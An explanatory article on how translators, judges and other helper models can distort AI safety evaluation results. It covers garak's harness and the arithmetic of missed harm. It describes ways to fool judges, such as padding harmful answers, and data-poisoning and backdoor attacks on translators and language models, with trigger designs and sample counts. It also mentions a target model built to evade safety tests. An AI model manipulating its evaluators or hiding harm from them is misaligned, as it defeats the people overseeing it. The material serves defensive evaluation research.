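# Translators, judges and other helper models as a weak point in AI safety evaluation

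## Which helper models does a safety evaluation use, and what does each one decide?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system will do things that its developer or the public doesn't want it to do, such as explaining how to commit a crime or handing over private data. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail before a real adversary does. Red-teaming a language model mostly means writing prompts that might draw out a harmful answer and then reading the answers.

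People can't read every output in a large safety evaluation. The test prompts in garak, a free and widely used testing tool, often produce tens of thousands of outputs, so the tool labels them automatically, according to garak's *Understanding detectors*. Evaluators also use models to translate prompts and answers, play the attacker or the user, and judge whether an answer was harmful. The AI model being tested for safety is the target model, and any other model that the evaluation relies on is a helper model. The harness is the software that sends test prompts to the target model, passes text between helper models and records the scores. Evaluators usually publish the result under the target model's name alone, although every helper model contributed to it.

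### One prompt through a multilingual harness

garak (the name stands for Generative AI Red-teaming & Assessment Kit) is a convenient case to follow, because its documentation covers each component separately. The current version, garak 0.18.0, has more than 190 probes, small programs that send prompts in the hope of causing one particular kind of failure. Detectors then check the answers for that failure. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a model behaves in Japanese, and one probe contains an English request for help with breaking into a stranger's email account.

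A translator turns the request into Japanese, and the translation determines what the evaluation tests. If "break into" is translated as "open", the target model receives an ordinary question about email, answers it harmlessly, and is credited with handling the original request safely.

The target model then answers in Japanese, five times per prompt by default. Another translator turns the answers into English. A detector gives each English version a score between 0.0 and 1.0, where 1.0 means the attack worked. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, another component converts the scores into passes and failures. The tool then prints a failure rate for the probe. Such a figure is usually called the attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts judged to have drawn a harmful response from the target model. If 60 of 1,000 answers count as harmful, the rate is 6%.

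Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write this rate in a way that makes the dependence on the detector plain:

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is one of N attack prompts, M(xᵢ) is the target model's answer, and E is whatever assigns the label, 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. Replacing E with another detector can change the rate even when the target model's answers stay the same. If the evaluation also uses a forward translator F and a backward translator B, the term inside the sum becomes E(xᵢ, B(M(F(xᵢ)))), so the label depends on F, B and E as well as the target model.

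garak's translation design follows from the fact that most of its components expect English. The evaluator has to specify one translator for each direction, or the run does not start. garak's *Translation Support* offers three remote services (DeepL, Google Cloud Translation and NVIDIA's Riva) and, for translation on the evaluator's own machine, loads MarianMT models by default. These are small translation-only models from Helsinki-NLP, a research group at the University of Helsinki. Translation back into English is a requirement for any detector that runs a model from the Hugging Face repository, since most of those models work only in English. The tool also translates keywords and trigger phrases for its probes and detectors, so a bad translation can damage the yardstick as well as the text.

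When a run begins, garak's *langservice* module loads the translators and checks that both directions are available, but it does not check how well they translate. All the probes and detectors in the run share these translators. This saves resources, but it also means that one faulty translator affects every multilingual result.

Garak's *attempt* page describes a record of each test that can hold the prompt, the target model's original output, the translation of that output and the detector's scores. A reviewer who speaks Japanese could use this record to compare the original output with its English translation, but the final percentage doesn't show whether anyone did.

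Other evaluators leave more of the work to people. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes and similar offices tested two models in ten languages. The institutes translated 699 English prompts by hand and by machine, and native speakers validated the translations. A third model, from a different family than either tested model, judged the answers. Annotators at the institutes also labelled answers in the languages they knew, and their labels overrode the judge's when the two differed. But English names left in translated prompts produced mixed-language text, which weakened the test.

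### How translators and judges work

A neural translator such as a MarianMT model learns from sentences paired with their translations, usually millions of pairs. Its encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment in context. Its decoder then writes the translation one fragment at a time, computing a probability for each possible next fragment given the source sentence x and the fragments y₁ to yₜ₋₁ already produced. Training makes the fragments in the reference translations more probable by increasing the sum of log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) over all the pairs. No term in that sum measures whether the translation preserves the meaning, so a translator can produce a fluent sentence with a clause missing. It will also learn whatever regularities the pairs contain, including mistaken or planted ones.

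The harness prompts a general language model with an instruction ("translate the following into English") and the text, and the model generates a continuation. The model learned to translate mostly as a by-product of training on text in many languages, and later training on instructions taught it to respond to such requests. The evaluator can ask for a literal translation that keeps the offensive parts, an instruction that a MarianMT model can't follow. But because the instruction and the text are in the same prompt, the model may treat a sentence in the text as a further instruction, a failure known as prompt injection. General models have usually had safety training as well, so they may decline to translate the passages an evaluator cares about.

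A judge is a model or classifier that decides whether a response counts as harmful, a refusal or acceptable. Evaluators can make one by prompting a general model with the criteria, followed by the original request and the response enclosed between markers, and asking for a verdict. The verdict depends heavily on how the criteria are worded. The garak judge for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) works this way, with Meta's Llama 3 70B as the default model and English as its language. Its default instructions count a response as unsafe only if it contains harmful content that addresses the request, so "Sure" with nothing after it counts as safe. Developers can instead fine-tune a judge, which means continuing a model's training on labelled responses until it reproduces the labels. The judge then applies the labellers' idea of harm, for the sort of text they labelled.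 *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) studied four fine-tuned judges: HarmBench's classifier, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and LLaMA Guard 3.

Erez and colleagues counted 82% of the built-in detectors that label outputs in garak 0.13.2 as rule-based, meaning that they search for fixed words or patterns, and 18% as model-based. Garak's developers test detectors against labelled examples to measure their quality, but some have not been measured this way, according to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* page.

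### The other helpers

An attacker model writes the test prompts, so it decides which questions the target model faces. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* describes a system in which a general-purpose model plays a hostile user over several turns. At each turn, the attacker writes an observation about the target's last answer, a thought about the goal, a strategy, and the next prompt. garak includes a version of this system that by default uses a small attacker model, Qwen3-4B, and allows at most five turns per conversation. An attacker that is weak or declines to attack makes the target model look safe.

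A setting in the same component can also lose results, even when every model works correctly. garak can run several conversations toward the same goal in parallel, and an internal judge stops them once an attack has worked. If an optional setting makes garak wait until all of them have ended, the detector that does the scoring never receives successes that occur in only some of the conversations on a given turn. The documentation has a warning about this in capital letters. garak's developers also recommend different models for attacker, target and judge, because using one model in several roles may produce false negatives, in which harmful responses are passed as safe.

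Tests of agents, meaning models that act through software tools, may add a simulated user or a simulated tool. For example, a model may write a customer's messages or invent a bank database's replies. These helpers determine the situation the target model faces. If the simulated customer gives up after one polite refusal, the target model never faces the pressure the test was supposed to apply. If the database returns nonsense, the target model may behave well simply because the scene is obviously a test. A judge often decides the result of these tests too. In garak's agent test, a separate model receives the attack, the tool under attack and the agent's response, and decides whether the attack exploited the tool.

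A refusal detector decides whether the target model declined, which is a different question from whether its answer was harmful. If the model replies only "Sure", garak's jailbreak judge should pass the response, while its refusal judge counts any attempt to answer as a successful attack. The simplest refusal detector in garak searches for phrases from a list of ChatGPT's English refusals and reports a successful attack if it finds none. A polite Japanese refusal that the translator renders in unusual English could match nothing on that list, producing a false positive, in which a safe response is flagged as harmful. garak also has a refusal classifier, fine-tuned on about 19,900 synthetic examples, that does not depend on exact wording.

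An agent's transcript can run to hundreds of pages, so an evaluator may have a summariser model condense it before a judge model or a person reads it. The summariser determines which evidence the judge or person sees. If it omits the one line in which the agent deleted a log file, no later step can restore that evidence. Truncation can also remove evidence. By default, garak's Hugging Face detectors cut off text that exceeds their length limit, so harmful content near the end of a long answer may go unscored.

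### Who or what can affect a helper

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can feed something in or change how the system behaves. For a safety evaluation, this includes the target model and every helper model, along with the data that shaped each helper, the services that run the helpers and the text that passes between models.

Suppliers of training data have the earliest chance to tamper with a helper model. Translation models learn from huge collections of sentence pairs, many gathered from the web, and anyone who can place text there can try data poisoning, which means planting examples to make the trained model misbehave on chosen inputs. The vendor has more direct control. A company that runs a translation service can change the model between two evaluations or put a filter in front of it, and the evaluator may notice only that the results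 changed. A model stored on the evaluator's own machine stays the same, but the evaluator still has to trust whoever made it.

The target model's output becomes the input of the translator, the summariser and the judge, so the target model can affect these helpers through what it writes. This route is specific to evaluation. Eiras and colleagues consider two ways this could go wrong. Somebody could build a model to evade safety tests, or an attacker's prompt could cause an ordinary model to add text aimed at the judge.

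Labels can be wrong without any adversary. Translators leave things out, judges misread sarcasm, and people choose the wrong settings. Such mistakes are probably the most common cause of wrong labels, and nobody could tell them from an adversary's work by looking only at the final percentage.

Manipulation is one of the two kinds of failure that matter most for whether an evaluation deserves trust. It occurs when someone, or the target model itself, causes a helper model to give a wrong output. For example, Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after harmful answers, leaving the harmful part intact. The judge model WildGuard had missed 2% of the harmful answers in their original form, but it classified all of the edited versions as safe. Because the researchers made the edits themselves, the experiment shows a weakness in the judge but not how readily a target model would exploit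 it.

Silent sanitisation occurs when a helper model removes, softens or refuses to process harmful content and the final score doesn't show it. This can happen without an attack. For example, the target model might answer the email question with working instructions in Japanese, which the translator turns into "there are several ways to access an account". The judge correctly labels that sentence safe, and the harmful answer is missing from the result.

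An evaluation can record when a helper model refuses to process an input. The software company DataRobot documents a safety test in which a content filter sometimes blocks adversarial prompts before they reach the judge. The test harness marks those cases as inconclusive and gives them no score. If it had dropped them without a record, the results would have left out the cases the filter rated most dangerous. The two failures can also occur together, since an attacker could poison a translator to make it soften certain answers.

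## How do a helper model's errors change the reported result?

Suppose an evaluator collects a target model's responses in Japanese, translates them into English and has a judge label the translations. Four numbers determine the harm rate the evaluator should expect to report. The true rate p is the share of the target model's responses that are harmful. A share r of those harmful responses still look harmful after translation, and the translator has softened the rest. The judge flags a share s of the translations that look harmful and a share f, its false positive rate, of those that look harmless.

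A response can add to the reported rate in two ways. It can be harmful, survive translation and trigger the judge, which happens to a share p·r·s of all responses. Or it can look harmless in English and the judge can flag it by mistake. The harmless-looking share is 1 − p·r, since it includes the softened responses as well as the safe ones. The reported rate q is the sum:

q = p·r·s + (1 − p·r)·f

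This assumes that the judge treats a softened response like any safe one, that the translator never makes a safe response look harmful, that every response gets a verdict, and that r, s and f are the same for all topics and languages. It also starts from the prompts as the target model received them. If the translator translated "break into" as "open" in a prompt, p itself has changed, and nothing below corrects for that.

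Take a true rate of 10%, with r = 0.8, s = 0.85 and f = 2%, and 1,000 responses:

| Responses | Number | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and still harmful in English | 80 | 68 |
| Harmful, but softened by the translator | 20 | 0.4 |
| Safe | 900 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 86.4 |

The harness missed about 32 of the 100 harmful responses, even though the reported figure of 8.6% looks close to the truth. The judge's errors account for 12 of the missed responses, and the translator's errors account for nearly 20 more.

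### Why the loss is hard to see

The 18 false alarms offset more than half of the 32 misses, so the reported count of harmful responses is 86 when the true count is 100. The reported percentage depends only on the number of flags, so a safe response flagged by mistake cancels out a harmful one that was missed. Reading the 86 flagged responses would expose the false alarms, but the misses are among the unflagged responses, which nobody reads.

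The errors cancel exactly at one true rate. Setting q equal to p gives p = f / (1 − r(s − f)), which is about 6% here. A target model with that rate gets a correct score even though the harness misses 19 of its 60 harmful responses. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 6% and too low when it is above. For example, a harmless model scores 2%, and a model that is harmful half the time scores 35%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of crossing point for a judge used alone.

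Narrowing the range of reported rates like this also distorts comparisons. If a developer halves the true rate from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls from 8.6% to 5.3%, only a 38% drop. Comparing two target models is even riskier, because the helpers may handle one model's style better than the other's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two systems that are both harmful half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. One system scores 46% and the other 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% of the second system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones.

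### Correcting for known errors

An evaluator who knows r, s and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (r(s − f))

In the example this is (0.0864 − 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.83), which gives back 10%.

The reported score isn't enough to calculate r, however, because p and r appear in the formula only as a product. A score of 8.6% fits a target model that is harmful 8% of the time with a perfect translator, 10% of the time with r = 0.8, or 40% of the time with r = 0.2. A harmless target model would score 2%, and so would one that answered every request harmfully if the translator removed all the harm. Running more prompts makes q more precise but doesn't separate p from r. Separating them requires reading original responses or running responses known to be harmful through the harness.

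The correction comes from medical testing. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a formula to correct it. Their formula is the one above with r = 1. Medical researchers call s the test's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The rapid test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, and the corrected estimate was 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. The same problem will arise when evaluators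 test a well-behaved model. If harm is rare, most of the judge's flags may be false alarms, and a small error in f, the false-alarm rate, can exceed the true rate of harm. The formula can even return a negative rate, for instance when the judge flags 1% of responses (q) but f was measured as 2%. Unless this is due to chance, someone measured f on text unlike the text in the test.

Correcting for only some of the errors can be worse than not correcting at all. In the example, an evaluator who corrects for the judge but forgets the translator gets 8.0%, which is further from the truth than the raw 8.6%. Another popular correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) uses it to show that false alarms inflate the apparent success of some attacks. In the example, precision is 79%,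 so the "corrected" rate would be 6.8%. This method removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful responses the judge missed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends the method but notes this limit. In the study by Schwinn and colleagues, people labeled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged, so there is no way to tell from the data how much harm that judge missed. Labeling only those responses was a reasonable way to save effort in a study of inflated attack success, but it would be a poor choice for showing that a model is safe.

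Most of the recent statistical work accounts for the uncertainty in the estimates of s and f. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that covers uncertainty from both the test responses and the human-labelled ones. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test responses and 200 labelled ones. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while theirs contained it about 95% of the time. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation, and it helps most when there are few labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses estimated error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below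 a safety threshold.

Estimating p from q gets harder as the denominator r(s − f) shrinks. In the example, the denominator is 0.664, so each point of sampling error in q becomes 1.5 points in p. If r were 0.2, it would become 6 points.

Borrowed error rates are a more serious problem, because they can make a wrong answer look certain. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the resulting error in the estimated gap. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead,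 but by 13 to 15 points rather than 4.8.

### When some responses get no verdict

Some responses never get a verdict because a translator refuses a passage, a judge returns something the harness can't read, or a service times out. Suppose this happens to 20% of responses, and 5% of the rest are harmful, with no mistakes among the verdicts. The known harmful responses are then 4% of the total, so the true rate is between 4%, if every unjudged response was safe, and 24%, if every one was harmful. This range can't be narrowed without further assumptions, and its width always equals the share of missing outcomes, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains. Helper errors also shift the range. With r, s and f from the earlier example, it would run from 3.6% to 23.6%.

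The statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds like these for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski developed the idea further from 1990.

Most evaluators prefer to report a single rate, which they can get by dropping the missing responses or counting them as safe. Dropping them assumes that they are harmful as often as the rest, and counting them as safe always gives the lowest rate the data allow. Neither makes sense if a helper refuses text because it is harmful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the translator refuses 60 of those and no others. The true rate is 10%, but dropping the 60 gives 4.3% and counting them as safe gives 4.0%. Reporting bounds would give a range of 4% to 10%, which includes the true rate. If the target model's harmful responses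 then become more explicit and the translator refuses 80 of them, the single reported rate falls to about 2%, although the model is no safer.

Evaluators can sometimes narrow the range. In the HIV survey, 19 of 244 participants refused the test. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled the refusers in age, education and other traits, which raised the share of positive tests only from 5.3% to 5.4%. An evaluator could weight responses by topic and language in the same way. But this works only if harmful and safe responses within each topic and language are equally likely to go missing, and content filters are designed to block harmful content more often.

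How a study counts unusable outputs also affects its results when the helper is a judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports on 52,500 judgments by seven models, the smallest of which gave an unreadable verdict 23% of the time. A model's error rate varied by up to 6.1 points depending on whether unreadable verdicts were counted as positive, counted as negative or dropped. *JudgeSense* (2026) records verdicts, refusals and malformed outputs separately, and warns that if refusals are left out, judges are compared on different sets of items. Marking blocked cases as inconclusive, as DataRobot does, at least preserves the count a reader needs to calculate bounds on the result.

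### When a test finds nothing

Even when an evaluation reports no harmful responses, the true rate of harmful responses, p, may be above zero. If the judge never raises a false alarm, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent tests is (1 − p·r·s)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 tests with perfect helpers, the bound is about 1%, which agrees with the rule of three (divide 3 by the number of tests). With r·s = 0.68, as in the earlier example, it rises to about 1.5%, and the evaluator would need about 440 tests to lower it to 1%. If r·s is 0.1, the bound is about 10%, and if r·s is zero, the tests provide no bound.

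The tests also have to be independent. At garak's default of five answers per prompt, 300 answers come from only 60 prompts. If the five answers to a prompt always agree, the evaluator has only 60 independent tests, and the bound is about 5% even with helper models that make no errors.

A result with no flagged responses can be a sign of a problem. A judge with a 2% false positive rate should flag about six of 300 safe responses, and the chance that it flags none is about 0.2%. An evaluator who sees no flags should suspect that the judge has stopped working or that the 2% estimate was wrong.

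*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real case of this in a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. The automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. If the check's results were taken as correct, the usual 95% bound would have put the failure rate below 4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction couldn't help, because the check had flagged no failures to scale up. The harness was partly the cause, because its final check didn't use the judge model's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125.

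### Errors in one language or topic

A single value of r can hide a translator's complete failure in one language when it works well in nine others. Suppose the 1,000 responses come from ten languages, 100 from each, with a true rate of 10% in every language. If the translator removes all the harm in one of them, that language's reported rate drops from 8.6% to 2%, but the overall rate drops only to 8.0%. Chance can move the overall rate by about 1.7 points in either direction, so nobody would notice the drop. If the translator instead removed all the harm in a topic that makes up 2% of the prompts, the overall rate would drop by about 0.1 points.

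Someone who wanted to hide a particular kind of harm would do best to corrupt a helper on that subject only. Reporting results separately for each language makes a larger failure visible. If one language has only two flags while the others average eight or nine, a count that low would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Languages can differ for legitimate reasons, so a low count is a reason to check the helper, not proof of a fault. A rare topic may have too few responses to show whether the helper is failing.

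Corrections for a helper model's errors also need separate error rates for different groups of responses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, measured a GPT-5.4 classifier's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and used them to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. This assumes that the error rates are constant throughout, as the paper acknowledges. One version of Shen and colleagues' method estimates separate error rates for responses grouped by the judge's confidence. Grouping by language or topic would suit a translated evaluation better, but each group would need its own human labels.

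### Errors that two helpers share

The product r·s is correct only if s is the judge's performance on translated text, but an evaluator may have measured it on responses written in English. Suppose the judge catches 85% of those but only 60% of translated ones, because the translator's wording is odd. The reported rate is then 6.6%, and correcting it with the 85% figure gives only 7.0%, while the true rate is 10%.

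The number of harmful responses missed also depends on how much the translator's and judge's errors overlap. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful responses, the translator softens 20 enough that the judge misses them, and the judge would fail to recognise 15 even in a perfect translation. If all 15 are among the softened responses, the harness misses 20 in total. If none are, it misses 35. Multiplying the two success rates (0.80 × 0.85) predicts 32 misses in both cases.

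Adding a second judge helps less when both judges make the same mistakes. If each judge misses 15% of harmful responses and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about 2%. If they miss the same responses, the full 15% will go undetected, and the judges' agreement will make the result look better supported than it is. Schwinn and colleagues found several kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

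An evaluator can send known harmful responses through the translator and the judge together, instead of measuring each helper separately and multiplying the rates. If h is the share of these responses that the judge flags, and f is the false positive rate of the same chain, then the corrected rate of harmful responses is p = (q − f) / (h − f), where q is the reported rate. The evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about how the helpers' errors overlap, but the known examples must still resemble the target model's actual harmful responses.

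## Can a translator be corrupted through its training data?

Data poisoning can make a translator fail on a single subject while barely changing the overall harm rate. In several experiments since 2020, researchers planted examples in a translator's training data that made it mistranslate one chosen phrase and left its other translations almost unchanged. Security researchers call the word or phrase that sets off planted behaviour the trigger.

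### Why a few sentence pairs can be enough

A translator learns how to translate a phrase mostly from the training pairs that contain it. Suppose that c pairs translate a German phrase correctly, and someone adds w pairs that all translate it wrongly in the same way. If m is the probability that the trained model gives the planted translation, the part of the training objective that concerns this phrase is

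w log m + c log(1 − m)

which is largest when m = w / (w + c). With no correct examples in the data, m is 1, even if there are only a few planted pairs among millions of others. Those millions of pairs don't contain the phrase, so they don't correct the mistake, and the mistake doesn't spoil what the model learns from them. With 1,000 correct examples, 32 planted pairs would give an m of only about 3%.

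A neural network, unlike a table of counts, may fail to learn from a handful of examples. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of planted examples on German-to-English translators in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*. They trained the translators on about 200,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks, and planted pairs that turned "immigrants" into "illegal immigrants" or "help refugees" into "stop refugees". With 32 planted pairs (0.016% of the data) and no correct examples of the phrase, the translator gave the planted wording in at least 65% of new sentences containing the phrase. For one phrase, 16 pairs were enough to pass 60%.

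A translator poisoned in this way still appears to work normally. One system that turned "help refugees" into "stop refugees" translated "refugees" and "help immigrants" correctly. Developers usually measure quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. The poisoned translators' BLEU scores on a general test set stayed about the same. On sentences about immigrants, the scores rose as Xu and colleagues planted more pairs, probably because those pairs were good translations apart from one word and gave the system more examples on the subject. A developer who judged sources of training data by BLEU might therefore consider the poisoned source useful.

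### Competition with correct examples

Most phrases already appear in the training data with correct translations, which compete with the planted one. In the small system, 16 correct examples of "immigrant" roughly doubled the number of planted pairs needed for an 80% success rate. The absolute numbers matter as well as the ratio. With equal numbers of correct and planted pairs, the planted translation appeared more often as both numbers grew from 16 to 1,024.

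Xu and colleagues also retrained the German-to-English system that had won a 2019 translation competition, using 29.6 million sentence pairs that included 6,356 correct examples of the words for "immigrant". The table's middle column gives the value of m that simple counting predicts.

| Planted pairs | Planted share of all examples of the word | Planted translation given |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 7% | 0.9% |
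| 1,024 | 14% | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 39% | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 56% | 96.4% |

The planted translation became the usual one when it made up about a quarter of the examples, so a phrase can be corrupted even when most of its examples are correct. The 2,048 planted pairs were only 0.007% of the training data, and the system's BLEU score stayed within half a point of the clean system's. But an attacker would have to plant thousands of pairs to corrupt a word this common, and Xu and colleagues thought that planting 4,096 would be costly.

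Planted pairs also have to get past the software that collects training data. It finds web pages that exist in two languages, matches their sentences and discards poor matches. Xu and colleagues ran Bitextor, the program behind one of the largest public collections of sentence pairs, on copies of news pages to which they had added either poisoned or clean pairs. At a strict setting, it accepted 35.2% of the poisoned pairs and 42.3% of the clean ones. The filter selects pairs that are good translations overall, and one wrong word makes a translation only slightly worse. Xu and colleagues assumed that a web crawler had already collected the pages, so their results don't show how often a crawler would collect a real attacker's pages.

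Later training on clean data largely removed the effect. Many developers take a translator someone else has trained and fine-tune it on their own text. When Xu and colleagues poisoned only the original training data, the planted translation appeared at most 3% of the time after clean fine-tuning, averaged over all the amounts of poison they tried. If the fine-tuning data had very few correct examples of "immigrant", the system couldn't translate the word at all, but with more examples it mostly translated the word correctly.

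This result may be too reassuring for an evaluator, because the fine-tuning set had 361,000 pairs and the original training set only 197,000. Someone who fine-tunes a large public translator on a few thousand pairs would probably overwrite much less of what the translator had learned. Clean original training also did not protect a system from poisoned fine-tuning. The released version of the competition winner gave the planted translation nearly 80% of the time after fine-tuning on data that included 32 planted pairs.

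### Poisoning through text in one language

An attacker may only need to plant sentences in the output language, without translations. Developers often have far more text in that language, such as English news, than translations. In a method called back-translation, they use a reverse translator to turn each English sentence into German, then train the German-to-English system on the resulting pairs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Putting words into the system's mouth* that planted English sentences can poison the final system.

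Suppose one of the English sentences calls Albert Einstein a "reprobate". If the reverse translator keeps the insult in the German, the pair is accurate and harmless. But translators sometimes leave out part of the source text, an error called under-translation. If the reverse translator leaves out the insult, the German sentence has Einstein's name but not the insult. The system trained on such pairs learns to add the insult when it translates Einstein's name into English.

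Commercial translation services also under-translate, not just weak research systems. Wang and colleagues had two commercial services translate a sentence containing this insult into German, French and Chinese, and five of the six translations left the insult out.

They then tested two poisoning methods on a system trained with 200,000 sentence pairs and 200,000 English sentences. One method planted sentences without checking how the reverse translator handled them. The other planted only sentences in which the reverse translator dropped the added word. Both planted 1,024 sentences, a large number for a dataset of this size.

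| Name or word | Added word | Clean examples of the name or word | Success without checking | Success with checked omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | madman | 14 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Albert Einstein | dopey | 21 | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| cigarette | wholesome | 77 | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| earth | flat | 342 | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Translations of "Van Gogh" were easy to corrupt because the clean data hardly mentioned him. "Earth" was much harder, since both "earth" and "flat" appeared hundreds of times with correct translations. Checking the attack sentences for omissions made little difference for Van Gogh, but it made the attack on "earth" workable. In a larger system, trained on five million sentence pairs and five million English sentences, 1,024 unchecked sentences about Einstein succeeded only 0.7% of the time, while the checked ones remained effective.

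### From one language to another

Evaluators who test in many languages often use one multilingual translator, and poisoned data in one language can affect another. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained a single system on nearly 99 million sentence pairs in English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. They planted 1,024 poisoned examples in the Malay–Javanese data and left the Indonesian–English data alone. The system still made the planted errors in 13% to 20% of test sentences when it translated from Indonesian to English. Malay and Indonesian share many words, and a multilingual system stores one representation for a word spelled the same in both, so an association learned in one language can carry over to the other.

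The effect didn't spread to source languages written in a different script. When Tamil triggers were planted in the Tamil–Javanese data, the errors appeared in about 62% of test translations from Tamil into English or Indonesian, but in none from English into Indonesian. English text doesn't normally contain words in Tamil script, so nothing triggered the errors.

Wang and colleagues used Malay–Javanese to represent low-resource language pairs, which have little digital text. Such pairs are a weak point because few people can check the data and automatic filters work badly on it. The researchers set two standard filters to discard the lowest-scoring fifth of the sentence pairs. Of the stealthiest of the three kinds of poisoned sentence pair planted in the data, one filter kept 99.9% and the other 97.1%. Native speakers who rated 50 translations into Malay and 50 into Indonesian gave the poisoned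 system almost the same accuracy scores as a clean one. However, the study used only six languages, and real low-resource pairs have much less data than Malay and Javanese.

### Planted omissions

Most of these experiments made a translator add an insult, which would tend to make a response look more harmful in a safety test. Missing text is a bigger concern for an evaluator. Li, Hu and Luo (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation to Truncate Translation*, planted examples that taught translators to stop translating a sentence at a trigger. They poisoned 0.1% of the training data for German-to-English and Mongolian-to-Chinese systems. The attack worked nearly 100% of the time, and scores for ordinary translations fell by less than one BLEU point.

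This result is the closest of these to silent sanitisation, because the output can be a fluent, accurate translation of only part of the sentence. Planted changes can also soften a text without shortening it. Xu and colleagues found that complimentary words such as "honest" were as easy to plant before "immigrants" as insulting ones.

### Language models used as translators

These results come from older systems built only to translate, and the largest experiment by Xu and colleagues used a design from 2019. They still matter for evaluations because garak's default local translators, the MarianMT models, are of the same general kind. But many evaluators now use a general language model, which learns to translate during its initial training on mostly web text (pretraining), before its training on instructions and safety (post-training).

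*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that poisoning a larger model didn't take more planted documents, even though its pretraining data contained more clean text to dilute them. The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

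The near-constant figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how many it would take to corrupt the translation of an everyday word. For "immigrant", an attacker needed thousands of pairs in a large dataset. The formula for m suggests that the difference comes from the number of correct examples. A trigger that never appears in ordinary text has no correct examples to counteract the planted ones, however large the dataset grows. For a common word, the number of correct examples usually grows with the dataset, so an attacker would have to plant more.

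The planted behaviours were also simple, and Anthropic describes them as "low-stakes". One does resemble a translation failure. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. They did not test whether planted behaviour would survive realistic post-training, which any model used as a translator in an evaluation has probably had.

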